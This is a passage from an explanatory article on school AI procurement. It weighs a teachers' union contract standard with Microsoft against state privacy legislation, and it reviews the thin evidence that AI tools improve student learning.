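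Opponents of the union's role also have an alternative from ExcelinEd, an education group founded by Jeb Bush, a former Republican governor of Florida. Its *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) would set minimum requirements for how schools buy, approve and continue to use AI tools. A state that adopted it could apply the same requirements to every supplier, whether or not the supplier had signed anything with a union. Conservatives and the AFT may therefore disagree more about who should write the rules than about whether schools need any.

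### A contract or a law?

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse makes the main case for legislation. In its campaign for AB 1159, it argued that one set of statewide minimum rules would spare schools from negotiating with "vendor after vendor". Teachers and students would get the protections even if the district missed a bad clause in a contract.

A law would also cover companies that have not signed the standard, including two that matter most to many schools, Google and the company behind Canvas. In 2026, a single breach of Canvas exposed hundreds of millions of records at thousands of institutions, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and the standard could not have helped those students.

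Contracts can also fail when a company breaks them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes how the Los Angeles school district signed a contract with an education technology start-up that then misused student data. A right to damages is worth little if the company has no money, which is a bigger risk with a start-up than with Microsoft.

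Weingarten largely agrees, and said in September that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state legal standards, Sparks reported. Her best defence of the contract is that schools were already using AI and could not wait for Congress. Microsoft's promises also apply in states with weak privacy laws if a district asks for them, and they cover details that California's legislators left out, such as AI agents that submit homework.

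A law can have weak rules or go unenforced. Echelman reported that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two influential industry groups, opposed AB 1159. The bill's final version kept its broad permission for product improvement. California's earlier law appeared strict but produced one public enforcement action in a decade. A district with the standard in its contract at least does not have to persuade a state official to take its case.

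Even so, the basic bans on selling student data and training AI on it belong in law. A child's privacy should not depend on which company her district buys from, or on whether an administrator sent Microsoft a request. Contracts are more useful for stronger terms and for details that change quickly. The standard would conflict with legislation only if companies used it as an excuse to oppose new laws, and the AFT's continued campaign for such laws makes that harder to do.

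### Privacy terms do not show that AI helps students learn

A product could comply with every clause of the standard and teach students nothing. Schools still have little evidence to help them choose. A Stanford review that Education Week reported in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. The rest might show, for example, that students who use AI get better grades, but they cannot rule out that better students were more likely to use it.

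In those 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This is a reason to prefer a tutor that asks questions to a chatbot that writes the essay, but the evidence is not strong enough to justify buying either for a whole district.

Evidence on long-term effects is even scarcer. *The FAIR in Education Act* (Fullilove, Mammino and Sheckells, 2026) reported in January that no long-term studies existed of how generative AI affects learning or young children's cognitive abilities. The lack of studies supports the Massachusetts union's caution, particularly for younger children, but it isn't evidence that AI damages learning.

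The standard could make some of this research harder. Principle 3 bars companies from using Covered Data for research, so Microsoft could not search students' chats to find out whether they had learned fractions. The ban is a sensible protection against companies that call product development "research". The data belongs to the district and its students. A district could therefore still export it and work with independent researchers, subject to privacy law, but few small districts have the staff to do so.

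The NEA's sample policy for school boards deals with the problem more directly by allowing a district to adopt an AI tool only once data supports its appropriateness and effectiveness. If no research exists, the district can run a trial, provided that someone collects and analyses the evidence promptly and there is an agreement to stop using the tool. A district could write that condition into its contract when it asks for the standard's privacy terms.
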